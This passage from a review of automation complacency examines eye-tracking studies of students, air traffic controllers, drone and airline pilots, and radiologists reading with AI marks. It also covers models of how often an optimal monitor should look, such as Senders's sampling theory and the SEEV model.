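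These results suggest another explanation for the growing difference between groups in the first half hour. People with poor alarms or none began to look more often, while people with good alarms kept looking at about the same rate. The researchers had expected people with good alarms to look less with experience, as the theory of growing complacency predicts. The experiment ended after 30 minutes, when Bagheri and Jamieson's constant-high group began to look more often, so it cannot test the later recovery. The group without an alarm had no automation to grow wary of, so its increase supports the idea that practice frees time for the gauges.

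Onnasch and colleagues counted a fault as detected if either the alarm or the participant caught it. The groups with alarms did not differ significantly on this joint score, and the researchers concluded that participants had adapted to their alarms very effectively. But neglecting the gauges barely lowers a joint score when the alarm is good. With the best alarm, a participant who never checked the gauges unprompted could still score 93.75%.

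The share of silent faults (those without an alarm) that people caught can be estimated from the published averages as (J − R) / (1 − R), where J is the joint detection rate and R is the alarm's reliability. This assumes that every fault with an alarm counted as detected, and the averages fit that assumption closely. With the best alarm, for example, the 13 participants faced 39 silent faults in total, and catching 13 of them gives exactly the published joint rate.

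| Alarm reliability | Silent faults per block | Joint detection rate | Share of silent faults caught (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 16 | 73.2% | 73% |
| 68.75% | 5 | 90.7% | 70% |
| 75% | 4 | 92.5% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 2 | 93.3% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 1 | 95.8% | 33% |

The groups that looked at the gauges least caught the smallest share of silent faults, as in Bagheri and Jamieson's study. Onnasch and colleagues call this behaviour adaptation, though other researchers might well call it complacency, and the data fit both terms. With the best alarm, people missed about two-thirds of the silent faults, but these occurred only once every ten minutes. The person and alarm together still detected more faults than in any other group.

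Participants looked less, but apparently not because they overestimated the alarm's reliability. When Onnasch and colleagues asked how reliable it had been, those with the 87.5% alarm estimated 80% on average and those with the 93.75% alarm estimated 87%, both significantly below the true figure. These low estimates are surprising because nobody told participants about the faults they missed, which should have made the alarm seem more reliable than it was.

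A warning light also complicates gaze measurement because it draws the eyes to the gauges. Looks that follow an alarm are responses to the automation, and only unprompted looks can catch failures that trigger no alarm. Onnasch and colleagues therefore analysed periods with and without an alarm separately. The increase in looking among people with the least reliable alarm occurred only when no alarm was showing, so they were checking the gauges more often without being prompted.

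The same distinction helps explain a result in Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues' *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (2019). The 96 participants each watched several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. They failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm gives people an alert to check, but they find a miss only if they check without being prompted.

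Unreliable automation can lead people to look more often than they would with no automation. Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Wickens and colleagues on simulated drone control, in which an audible alarm sounded for 60% of the events it should have. Participants with the alarm looked at the task it supported more than a group without it did, yet performed worse on that task. Looking too little cannot explain their worse performance, though someone who judged them only by the events they missed might have called them complacent.

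How often people look also depends on what the experimenter tells them to put first. In *When automation fails*, Stasch and Mack had 48 people do a version of the flight simulation in which automation could handle the tracking task. Participants made about 476 fixations on the tracking task when they did it by hand, 465 when the automation failed half the time and 234 when it worked perfectly. With perfect automation, people told to put tracking first made about 281 fixations on it, compared with 188 for those told to give all tasks equal priority. The researchers also used scores that rewarded participants for switching between tasks less or more, depending on their instructions, so some of this difference reflects training.

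Instructions may account for part of the disagreement between the 1993 experiment and its replication. The original experimenters told participants to focus on tracking and fuel, whereas Bagheri and Jamieson describe the three tasks as equally important. Participants who thought the gauges mattered as much as the other tasks would have had more reason to check them, especially in the constant-low group, where failures were frequent. Bagheri and Jamieson did not identify a cause, but they suspected a difference in procedure because they lacked some details of the original experiment.

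## Controllers, pilots and radiologists: fewer looks and missed failures

Most participants in the flight-simulation experiments were students or novices with little training on the task. Professionals have searched their displays for years, so if they look less often when automation helps them, unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the cause. The best-known evidence of this kind comes from air traffic controllers. Researchers compared each controller's looking with and without an automated aid.

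### The same conflict with and without an aid

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers. They handled simulated traffic under "Free Flight", a proposed system in which pilots choose more of their own routes and share decisions with controllers. An automated aid checked for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other.

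In the first experiment the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it than without it. In the second experiment the aid failed to warn of one conflict. Each controller also faced the same conflict in a session without the aid, and controllers detected it better in that session.

Metzger and Parasuraman also recorded where the controllers looked. The controllers who missed the conflict when the aid failed made fewer fixations on the radar display with the aid than without it. Those who detected the conflict both times showed no such difference.

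This is stronger evidence than a detection rate. A controller who could not recognise the conflict would probably have missed it in both sessions, so the manual session checks whether that person could see it. Comparing controllers with themselves also removes differences in how much people habitually scan. The drop in looking appeared in the controllers who missed the conflict, as expected if looking less caused the miss.

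### The problem of grouping people by outcome

Metzger and Parasuraman divided the controllers by whether they caught the conflict. Grouping people by outcome can produce the published pattern even if the aid has no effect on looking.

Suppose that every controller makes either 60 or 100 radar fixations in a session, with equal probability, whether or not the aid is on. A controller who makes 60 has a 50% chance of catching the conflict, and one who makes 100 has a 90% chance. Among those who miss it, the share who made only 60 fixations is:

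(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 83%

Their average is therefore about 67 fixations. By the same calculation, controllers who catch the conflict average about 86. If one session has no influence on the other, the groups look like this:

| Group | Fixations with the aid | Fixations without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the conflict with the aid, caught it without | 67 | 86 |
| Caught it both times | 86 | 86 |

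In this example, the aid changed nothing. The first group seems to have relaxed when the aid was on, and the second seems to have stayed alert, only because the analysis picked out people who happened to look less in that session. Looking less does cause misses here, so the pattern would still be evidence that looking matters, but not that automation made people look less.

Two further comparisons can expose the problem. If the aid reduces looking, the average for all controllers should be lower with the aid than without it. In the example, both averages are 80. Also, if the example is right, controllers who caught the conflict with the aid but missed it manually should have looked less in the manual session than with the aid.

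Chance cannot explain the whole result, because controllers in the example catch the conflict equally often in both sessions, while the real controllers did better without the aid. But the aid could have harmed detection without making controllers look less. A controller who saw two aircraft converging might have assumed they would pass safely because the aid gave no alert. If so, the aid caused the extra misses, and the difference in looking was ordinary variation.

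Cause and effect could also run the other way, because detecting a conflict adds fixations. A controller who spots one looks back and forth between the two aircraft to judge their courses, then watches them while resolving the problem. A controller who missed the conflict with the aid but caught it without the aid would make these extra fixations only in the manual session, while one who caught it both times would make them in both sessions. To exclude these fixations, researchers have to count only those made before the conflict became visible.

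The design has other limits:

- With one failure per controller, luck decides many of the group memberships. If everyone had a 70% chance of catching the conflict, 42% of controllers would get a different result on a second attempt (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).
- Splitting a sample of busy professionals leaves small subgroups. A comparison of ten people with themselves has an 80% chance of finding a difference only when the average change is about as large as the standard deviation of the individual changes. "No difference" among the successful controllers could therefore hide a moderate drop.
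- A significant drop in only one subgroup does not establish that the two subgroups changed differently, which again takes a test of the interaction.

Even if controllers did look less often with the aid, it would still be unclear how many looks were enough. They had to find only the conflicts the aid missed, so the manual session is not a standard for how often they should have looked.

### What controllers look at instead

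A count of fixations on the whole radar display, like a count for a whole gauge panel, doesn't show whether the controller looked at the part that mattered. In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) used both fixed areas of interest and areas centred on individual aircraft. The study had 24 novices, who each worked six 16-minute radar scenarios.

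Controllers who look less at the radar may also be looking more at the decision aid. In a simulation by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sixteen controllers worked with paper flight strips, with electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or with software that predicted conflicts and let them try out solutions. With more automation, the data controller, who assists the radar controller, was still working but looked less at the radar and more at the aid. This shift was efficient only if the aid showed everything the radar did, including conflicts the software failed to predict.

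Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, used eye tracking in the field to help explain why some aircraft in Swedish airspace came too close to each other in 2011 and 2012 although the conflict detection tool was working as designed. They suggested that time spent examining the tool's possible conflicts may leave controllers less time to find conflicts unaided, so a controller could miss something because the tool had given them too much to check. They described the problem as far from resolved, and their suggestion does not establish that this trade-off caused the Swedish events.

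Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, looked for changes in attention when an automated aid was unreliable. Their controllers handled both ordinary aircraft and "freely maneuvering" aircraft, for which they were no longer responsible. Reliable automation helped them detect conflicts better and sooner than they did manually. Their performance on the main task fell significantly with imperfect automation, with a marginal trend towards worse results when the aid tended to miss conflicts than when it tended to give false alarms.

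The controllers' eye movements to the freely maneuvering aircraft did not differ, so there is no evidence that they looked at those aircraft less. But this is a poor test for complacency, because the controllers had little duty to watch those aircraft and could keep glancing at them while neglecting the traffic that the aid was supposed to cover. The experiment therefore links imperfect automation to worse performance but does not show that a change in looking was the cause.

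Controllers can perform worse even when they look just as much. In *Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control*, Willems and Truitt (1999) had controllers either direct traffic as usual or only monitor it, as they might if aircraft kept themselves apart. Each controller worked four 30-minute scenarios with moderate or heavy traffic. The number and duration of fixations did not change when controllers only monitored.

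But the controllers knew less about what was happening when they only monitored. When Willems and Truitt asked them questions about the situation as they worked, they answered more slowly if they were monitoring. Heavy traffic made their answers much slower when they were monitoring, but not when they were in active control. After monitoring scenarios, they also put fewer aircraft back in their correct positions. They did not think their awareness had declined.

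The order of the controllers' looks did change. Willems and Truitt measured how well each fixation predicted the next, which is also the idea behind gaze transition entropy, and found less structure when controllers had heavy traffic or were in active control. Scanning was therefore more structured in the monitoring sessions, where awareness was poorer. The researchers thought that half an hour might be too short to alter well-practised habits, so a longer session could still reduce the number of looks. In these sessions, though, a researcher who relied on fixation counts would have found nothing wrong with the controllers' monitoring.

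An early feasibility study, *Comparison of two point-of-gaze measurement systems on a dynamic ATC simulation*, also cast doubt on the idea that controllers make errors simply because they do not see a problem developing. It identified at least three causes of error, but the sample was small and the result tentative.

### Drone pilots with four kinds of alarm

The drone experiment that Onnasch and colleagues cite, in which people with an imperfect alarm looked more and performed worse, shows in more detail what people do when automation misses things. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots each fly a simulated drone on one practice leg and nine experimental legs. The pilots reported on known targets, searched a camera image for camouflaged ones and monitored gauges for system failures.

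There were ten gauge failures, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no alarm, and another had an alarm that always worked. The other two groups had alarms that were "60% reliable", which meant four errors each. One alarm gave three false alarms and missed one failure. The other gave one false alarm and missed three failures, so it sounded for 70% of them. The experimenters told pilots whether their alarm was perfect and, if it wasn't, which kind of error to expect.

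Wickens and colleagues distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Reliance means not checking the gauges while the alarm is silent, and compliance means turning to them quickly when it sounds. The team reported dwell shares for quiet periods, when pilots were flying and searching, and measured the speed of the first glance during busy periods, when pilots were inspecting a target.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
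|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwell share on gauges, quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Dwell share on camera image, quiet periods | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Camouflaged targets found, quiet periods | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Gauge failures detected, quiet periods | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gauge failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Time to first look at gauges, busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |

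Pilots with the perfect alarm caught every failure while spending less than half as much of their time looking at the gauges as pilots without an alarm. This shift of attention was efficient, and it was reasonable because the experimenters had told them the alarm was perfect. They spent more time looking at the image but did not find more camouflaged targets. They never faced a failure that the alarm missed, so the result does not show how they would have coped with one.

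Pilots whose alarm mostly missed failures looked at the gauges more than pilots with no alarm, which is the opposite of complacency. This seems to have left them less time for the camera image, and they found the fewest camouflaged targets, though the differences were only marginally significant.

The pilots still missed 42% of gauge failures in busy periods. Their extra looking occurred in quiet periods, when they missed none, so looking too little could still explain the misses. Wickens and colleagues did not report dwell shares for the periods in which pilots missed failures. The pilots may have checked the gauges often when they had time and hardly at all when they were zooming in on a target.

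The group with mostly false alarms missed even more failures, 58% in busy periods, but for a different reason. Its alarm sounded for nine of the ten failures, so a silent alarm cannot explain most of the misses. After hearing the alarm, the pilots took 16 seconds on average to look, more than half the time available. They then took about seven more seconds to respond, which Wickens and colleagues attributed to checking whether the alarm was genuine. These pilots complied too little with the alarm, so it would be a mistake to call them complacent.

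Some of the figures are uncertain or inconsistent. The statistical tests appear to include about 30 of the 39 pilots, or seven or eight per group. Each group's dwell shares for the four areas of the display total between 104% and 111%, which is impossible if the areas do not overlap. Scaling each total to 100% leaves the order of the groups unchanged, with gauge shares of 12.5%, 5.2%, 10.4% and 16.7%. The drop in looking with the perfect alarm is statistically clear, but the evidence for an increase with the miss-prone alarm depends on a one-sided test. In busy periods, pilots without an alarm took an average of 19 seconds to look at a failure but only 11.5 seconds to respond to one. These averages probably cover different sets of failures, since people rarely respond before they look.

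### Airline pilots and mode displays

An airliner's autopilot works in modes, such as holding an altitude or following a programmed descent. A small part of the main flight display shows which modes are active. Some modes change without any action by the pilot, and a pilot who doesn't notice may expect the aircraft to do one thing while the autopilot does another.

*What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) described a study of this problem by Boeing, NASA and the University of Illinois before the results were ready. Ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a simulated one-hour flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with an experimenter as the second pilot. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes and staged events that tested monitoring, including three artificial changes to the mode display. After the flight, they tested how well the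 pilots understood the automation.

*Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, by Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007), reports that pilots looked much more at basic flight information, such as airspeed and altitude, than at indications of what the automation was doing. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, or to notice when a mode changed by itself. Some looked at the mode display without understanding what it meant for the flight.

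In this experiment, few looks at the automation did accompany missed changes. But the experiment measured only how pilots divided their attention on a highly automated aircraft. It had no flights without automation for comparison, so it could not show that automation made pilots look less, which Metzger and Parasuraman tried to show. Pilots may have given the mode display a small share of their attention because they were overconfident, because the display is small and takes little time to read, or because they were trained to watch airspeed and altitude first.

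Watching basic information such as airspeed and altitude can also be a reasonable way to monitor an autopilot. If the wrong mode is active, the aircraft will sooner or later fly at the wrong speed or height, and a pilot who watches those values will notice. The delay before the pilot notices matters most near the ground. Artificially changing only the mode label is an awkward test of this strategy, because the aircraft continues to fly correctly and the pilot can't detect the change from airspeed or altitude.

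Mumaw asked whether monitoring fails because pilots scan poorly or because they don't know what to expect from the automation. Telling pilots to look more often would help with poor scanning, but a pilot who doesn't know that a mode can change by itself has no reason to look for the change when it happens. Mumaw also noted that pilots had no clear guidance on how to monitor a modern cockpit. The airlines had not set the standard needed to judge whether a pilot was complacent.

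### Radiologists reading with AI

Radiologists now face a similar problem when AI marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. If the AI misses a cancer, the radiologist has to find it unaided. Unlike a cockpit gauge, the X-ray does not change, and the radiologist decides when to stop searching it. Radiologists can therefore monitor too little by stopping early or by skipping parts of the image.

Experienced readers can do much worse when AI misses a cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a study in *Radiology*, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader detects) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI gave false-negative suggestions. Readers also had lower fixation rates and looked for less time in those cases. Taib, Partridge and colleagues appear to have outlined the same study in a meeting abstract, *Automation bias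 in action*. They tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience, and compared each reader with themselves.

In one respect, this result comes closer to demonstrating complacency than the controller result. The researchers selected cases by what the AI did, which they controlled, not people by whether they had missed something. The ordinary variation that could have misled Metzger and Parasuraman is therefore much less of a problem.

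It is still uncertain whether looking less causes radiologists to miss cancers or missing cancers causes them to look less. Radiologists who notice a possible cancer go back to it and examine its edges, so detecting one adds fixations. If they dismissed cancers they had already seen because the AI hadn't marked them, they would miss more cancers and therefore look less. Counting the looks before a radiologist first reaches the cancer would help separate these explanations, as would measuring the proportion of missed cancers that radiologists never looked at.

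AI marks also draw the eye, as alarm lights do. AuntMinnie reports that readers spent 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none. The fair comparison for a case where the AI missed a cancer is therefore the same mammogram read without AI.

Radiologists can also be more accurate when they look at less of the image. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) compared reading with and without AI on mammograms from 75 women with breast cancer and 75 without. The 12 radiologists came from ten institutions and had between four and 32 years' experience, according to HealthDay's *AI support improves breast cancer detection accuracy in mammography* (2025). With AI, their accuracy improved, and they spent more time looking at the cancers while covering less of the breast overall.

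On average, then, this was an efficient shift of attention, but the average obscures the cases that matter for complacency. A radiologist who searches less outside the marked areas will save time and lose little when the marks are right, but may miss a cancer when they are wrong. Radiologists don't know in advance which cases the AI has got wrong, so the same habit leads to both results. Experiments mostly measure the benefit of searching less if they average over all cases, and the harm if they report only the cases the AI missed.

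Half of the women in the Gommers study had cancer, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in ordinary screening. Radiologists who see cancer this often may search more thoroughly than they would at work.

AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports Gommers and colleagues' concern that AI could steer fixations towards the areas it marks as suspicious and so encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when it is wrong. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), they are now studying whether AI information should appear at once or only on request. They are also trying to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that radiologists could use it only where it is likely to help.

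### A chest X-ray study in which readers searched more

AI marks do not always narrow the search. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which contained a single nodule or mass. The radiologists believed that the boxes on the images came from an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, but the researchers had arranged the boxes to match those figures. Of the 120 nodules or masses, 96 had a correct box and 24 had none.

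When the box was correct, radiologists first looked at the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner than without boxes. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image, and their gaze covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this as finding the nodule fast and then verifying thoroughly. In the Gommers study, by contrast, gaze coverage fell.

The order of the sessions weakens this result. All three radiologists read the images with boxes first and without them at least two weeks later. They may have been quicker the second time because they had practised the task or remembered some images, rather than because the boxes were gone.

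The published detection figures also allow a calculation of how the radiologists did on the 24 nodules without a correct box, by subtracting the boxed nodules that they found from the total:

| | Unboxed nodules found, session without boxes | Unboxed nodules found, session with boxes | Median lung coverage without boxes | Median lung coverage with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 14 of 24 | 17 of 24 | 68.0% | 85.5% |
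| Radiologist 2 | 16 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 46.8% | 52.9% |
| Radiologist 3 | 11 of 24 | 13 of 24 | 62.4% | 73.9% |

The coverage figures come from images with correct boxes. Radiologists 1 and 3 found slightly more of the unboxed nodules when other images had boxes, while radiologist 2 missed nearly all of them. Practice is unlikely to explain radiologist 2's increase from 2 nodules to 16, because the other two found slightly fewer in the later session. An average over the three would have hidden that radiologist 2 accounted for the whole loss.

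Radiologist 2 also covered the least of the lungs and read fastest, with or without boxes, which fits the idea that this reader searched too little. But radiologist 2 covered more of the lungs with boxes than without, at least when the boxes were correct, so the boxes did not always reduce how much of the lungs a reader looked at.

Deferring to the AI could explain the misses just as well as poor searching could. Of the 12 healthy images with a false box, radiologist 2 read seven correctly without the boxes but only two with them. Boxes draw the eye, so this reader probably looked at the marked spots and accepted the AI's opinion anyway. Radiologist 2 could also have seen an unboxed nodule and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. Gaze data for the 22 unboxed nodules that this reader missed could distinguish the two explanations, but the main gaze analysis covers only correctly boxed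 nodules.

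## How often an optimal monitor would look

A controller who makes fewer fixations on the radar, or a radiologist who covers half of the lungs, has looked too little only if the task required more. The experiments on students, controllers and radiologists did not compare people with an optimal monitoring rate, which is how often an ideal monitor would look given how often failures occur, how much harm a missed failure does, and how much time and attention each look takes. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate this rate, and the results differ so much that the same person can look too often by one method and too rarely by another.

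### Complacent, sceptical and eutactic monitoring

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued for such a standard in *Attention and complacency* (2000). They wrote that to call behaviour complacent is to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", which they considered undesirable. They argued that a missed signal cannot justify the blame, because even an ideal monitor misses some.

Suppose a person can check one display per second and has six equally important displays to watch. A failure on any of them stays visible for three seconds. Someone who checks the displays in order returns to each every six seconds and catches half of the failures. No other order catches more, so even an optimal monitor would miss 50% of them. A person with time to spare may also do better to accept some misses if each look takes attention away from other important work.

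In a 2003 paper, *Monitoring, complacency, scepticism and eutactic behaviour*, Moray named three kinds of monitor. A complacent monitor looks less often than the optimum, a sceptical monitor looks more often, and a eutactic monitor (from the Greek for "well ordered") matches it. Under these definitions, complacency depends only on how often a person looks, not on what they catch or miss. Scepticism is also an error, because unnecessary looks at the automation take time from other tasks.

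Kujala and Lappi (2021) argue similarly about driving research that anyone who explains a crash by inattention needs a definition and measure of inattention that do not depend on the crash.

### Senders's theory: look as often as the display requires

The psychologist John Senders proposed the best-known standard in the 1960s. He took it from the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, which communication engineers use to work out how often to measure a changing signal. The theorem uses the signal's bandwidth, W, which for a gauge is the highest frequency in the pointer's movement, in cycles per second (hertz, or Hz). Evenly spaced samples allow an engineer to reconstruct the whole signal if there are at least 2W of them per second:

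looks per second = 2W

If a pointer swings back and forth once every ten seconds and a person looks once per swing, the pointer is in the same place at every look and seems not to move. Two looks per swing can reveal the movement, but the rate must be slightly above 2W to guarantee it, because both looks could fall as the pointer passes the middle. A gauge with a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz therefore needs about 0.2 looks per second, or one every five seconds.

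The required rate falls by half if people can read the pointer's speed and direction, as well as its position, at a glance. A 1955 extension of the theorem gives W looks per second in this case, so a monitor needs to look at the same gauge only once every ten seconds.

Neither version accounts for the automation. In the 1993 flight simulation, the pointers wavered in much the same way whatever the automation's reliability, so by Senders's standard every group should have looked equally often, and as often as people with no automation. If this is the right standard, almost any drop in looking when automation takes over is complacent. But the theorem gives the rate needed to follow everything the pointer does, and a person supervising automation only needs to notice the failures.

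### How observers compared with the theory

Senders tested his theory on people who watched dials by hand. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*, describe both sets of experiments and report a much larger replication. In the first experiment, published in 1964, five undergraduates watched four dials with bandwidths from 0.08 to 0.64 Hz and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. They did this for an hour a day for 30 days, while a camera filmed their eyes for three minutes of each hour. A straight line fitted their looking almost perfectly:

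looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

These observers looked at each dial between a quarter and a half more often than 2W requires. Senders's later experiments, which he reported in his 1983 thesis, gave a different result. Five high-school students with at least ten hours of training watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz. Their looking again followed a line closely, but a much flatter one:

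looks per second = 0.18 + 0.61W

| Bandwidth of dial | Looks per second, 2W standard | Looks per second, W standard | Looks per second, from the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 Hz | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 0.12 Hz | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 Hz | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.32 Hz | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 0.48 Hz | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

By the 2W standard, these students were, in Moray's terms, sceptical about the two slowest dials, roughly eutactic on the third and complacent about the three fastest. By the W standard, they were sceptical about the five slowest dials and almost exactly eutactic on the fastest. Whether they count as sceptical or complacent about the 0.20 Hz and 0.32 Hz dials therefore depends on whether a glance reveals a pointer's speed.

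Senders suggested that the students tended to forget where the slow pointers were, so they checked them again and had less time for the fast ones. Eisma and colleagues point out that being able to read a pointer's speed cannot explain why the two experiments differed, because people could presumably read it in both. Total demand cannot explain the difference either, because the bandwidths add up to 1.2 Hz in each experiment, so the theory required 2.4 looks per second in both. According to the fitted lines, the undergraduates made about 3.1 looks per second and the high-school students about 1.8.

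Eisma and colleagues also found the flatter line when they showed 86 university students seven 90-second videos of six dials, with the same bandwidths as in the thesis, and recorded their eye positions 2,000 times a second. The slope was 0.61 in the first video that participants saw and 0.68 in the last, with an intercept of about 0.2 throughout. The students had practiced for only 20 seconds with a single dial, yet their looking closely matched that of Senders's trained observers. This casts doubt on Senders's claim that people must learn the bandwidths before the theory applies to them.

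Looking more often than 2W did not ensure good detection. Participants looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as the theorem requires, but pressed the key within half a second for only 31% of its crossings, compared with at least 46% for each of the other dials. The theorem guarantees only that the samples are enough to reconstruct the dial's movement. A crossing can still fall between two looks, and inferring it afterward does not help a participant who must respond within half a second.

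The participants also did not look at regular intervals. Eisma and colleagues recorded pointer positions and eye movements together, which Senders could not do in the 1960s, so they could check what each dial showed when participants looked at it. Participants were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the limit as when it was 45° away. Fast pointers also attracted more looks, whether they were moving towards the limit or away from it.

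Senders had anticipated this possibility. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior*, a review by Eisma, Hancock and de Winter, describes three models from Senders's thesis. In the periodic model, people look at fixed intervals. In the random constrained model, the timing is random but each dial gets its proper share of looks. In the conditional model, the chance of looking at a dial depends on its state. The 2018 results support the conditional model over the periodic one.

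Conditional looking can be better than periodic looking. If a pointer is far from its limit and moving slowly, a person can safely look away for longer than a rate of 2W implies and spend the time on a dial that is close to its limit. They could therefore look at a dial less often than Senders's standard requires without being complacent. The advantage is smaller for automation failures that start without warning, because a person can tell little from the last look about when the next failure will come.

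People may rely partly on peripheral vision to choose where to look. In a pilot test for the 2018 study, with larger dials and upright limit marks, one participant did the task satisfactorily while looking only at the centre of the screen. *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) repeated the dial task with everything hidden except the area around the point of gaze. Without peripheral vision, people no longer divided their attention effectively between the dials. The paper concluded that people looked at fast dials mainly because movement attracted their eyes, not because they had learned which dials were fast. A line that resembles the theorem's prediction is therefore weak evidence that people calculate, or even approximate, an optimal rate.

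### What looking costs, and how information goes stale

Senders's theory assumes that looking at an instrument has no downside and that every crossing is equally important. Later models drop both assumptions. In a model that Jaime Carbonell published in 1966, instruments wait in a queue for a person's attention. Looking at one means postponing the others, and each instrument's risk grows with the time since the person last looked at it. The risk is the probability that the pointer will pass its limit, multiplied by the severity of the consequences. The best policy is to look next at the instrument with the highest risk. Carbonell, Ward and Senders tested the model experimentally in 1968, but it has received little attention since.

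Thomas Sheridan (1970), in *On how often the supervisor should sample*, used the value of information to develop a procedure for choosing how long to wait between looks at a process. He assumed that the supervisor resets the controls after every look, using the best information available. The setting suits the process well at first, but fits less and less well as the process drifts and the information becomes out of date. The supervisor has to decide when a new look would improve the setting enough to justify taking it.

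Sheridan used a method called preposterior analysis, which calculates what a look is worth before anyone takes it. The supervisor lists what the look might reveal, works out the best response to each possibility, and averages the benefits, weighting each by the probability of that possibility. If a look would lead to the same response whatever it revealed, it is worth nothing.

A simplified version, which is an illustration and not Sheridan's own model, shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose that the loss from an outdated setting starts at zero after each look and grows by an amount k every second, and that each look costs c. If the supervisor looks every g seconds, the average loss per second is kg/2, and the looks cost c/g per second:

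cost per second = c/g + kg/2

The total loss is lowest when the gap between looks is g = √(2c/k), where c is the loss from each look and k is how fast information goes stale. The best gap doubles if the loss from each look quadruples, and halves if information goes stale four times as fast. No single rate is correct for a given display, because a person should look at it less often when they have more urgent work elsewhere.

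*Supervisory sampling and control* (Sheridan and Rouse, 1972) compared people with an optimum of this kind. Participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose when to sample it. Their score combined a penalty for sampling with the squared error of their predictions. They departed from the optimum in several consistent ways. For example, they were reluctant to wait long between samples even when waiting was optimal, which made them sceptical in Moray's terms.

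Sheridan and Rouse also looked for the task parameters that would have made each person's behaviour closest to optimal, then compared these with the real ones. This helps to distinguish people who look too seldom because they underestimate the failure rate from people who know the rate and still look too seldom.

### The SEEV model: describing attention or prescribing it

An older disagreement about pilots shows why a standard must account for both the frequency and the importance of events. Paul Fitts and colleagues recorded the eyes of 40 pilots during landings and argued in 1950 that the number of fixations per second on an instrument indicates how important it is. Moray later suggested that the pilots might have looked most at certain instruments because the pointers on them moved fastest. Nobody could settle the disagreement because Fitts's team had not recorded the instrument readings.

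The SEEV model, which Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed in the early 2000s, includes both influences. The name stands for salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its usual additive form, the model is:

P = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P is how likely a person is to look at an area. S is its salience, or how much it stands out. EF is the effort of moving the eyes or head to it. EX is expectancy, or how often something happens there, and V is value, or how much it matters to notice what happens there. The lower-case letters are weights for the four influences. Effort has a minus sign because people tend to avoid long eye movements.

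Researchers use the full equation to predict where people actually look, including their mistakes. They rate each area of a display on the four properties, choose or fit the weights, and check the predictions against recorded gaze. For example, a flashing but trivial light scores highly on salience, so the model correctly predicts that people will look at it.

To prescribe behaviour, researchers drop salience and effort and keep only expectancy and value. An ideal monitor goes where important things often happen, however dull or distant the display. Expectancy must also come from the real event rate and not from what the person believes. An invented example with all weights set to one shows the difference:

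| | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Full equation | Expectancy and value only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking window | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Gauge panel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gauge panel's share | | | | | 36% | 44% |

A person who gives the gauges 36% of their looks matches the full equation's prediction, but that share is below the optimum under the prescriptive version. A good fit between the full equation and someone's gaze therefore does not show that the person monitored well.

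An ideal monitor would make somewhat fewer long eye movements, because they take more time and the person sees little during them. Eisma and colleagues rearranged the six dials so that the fast ones were either in the middle of the display or near its edges. With the fast dials in the middle, participants looked at the fastest 0.55 times a second and the slowest 0.13 times. In the most awkward arrangement, the figures were 0.43 and 0.25. This apparent preference for dials that are easy to reach is an error only to the extent that it exceeds what the longer movement time justifies.

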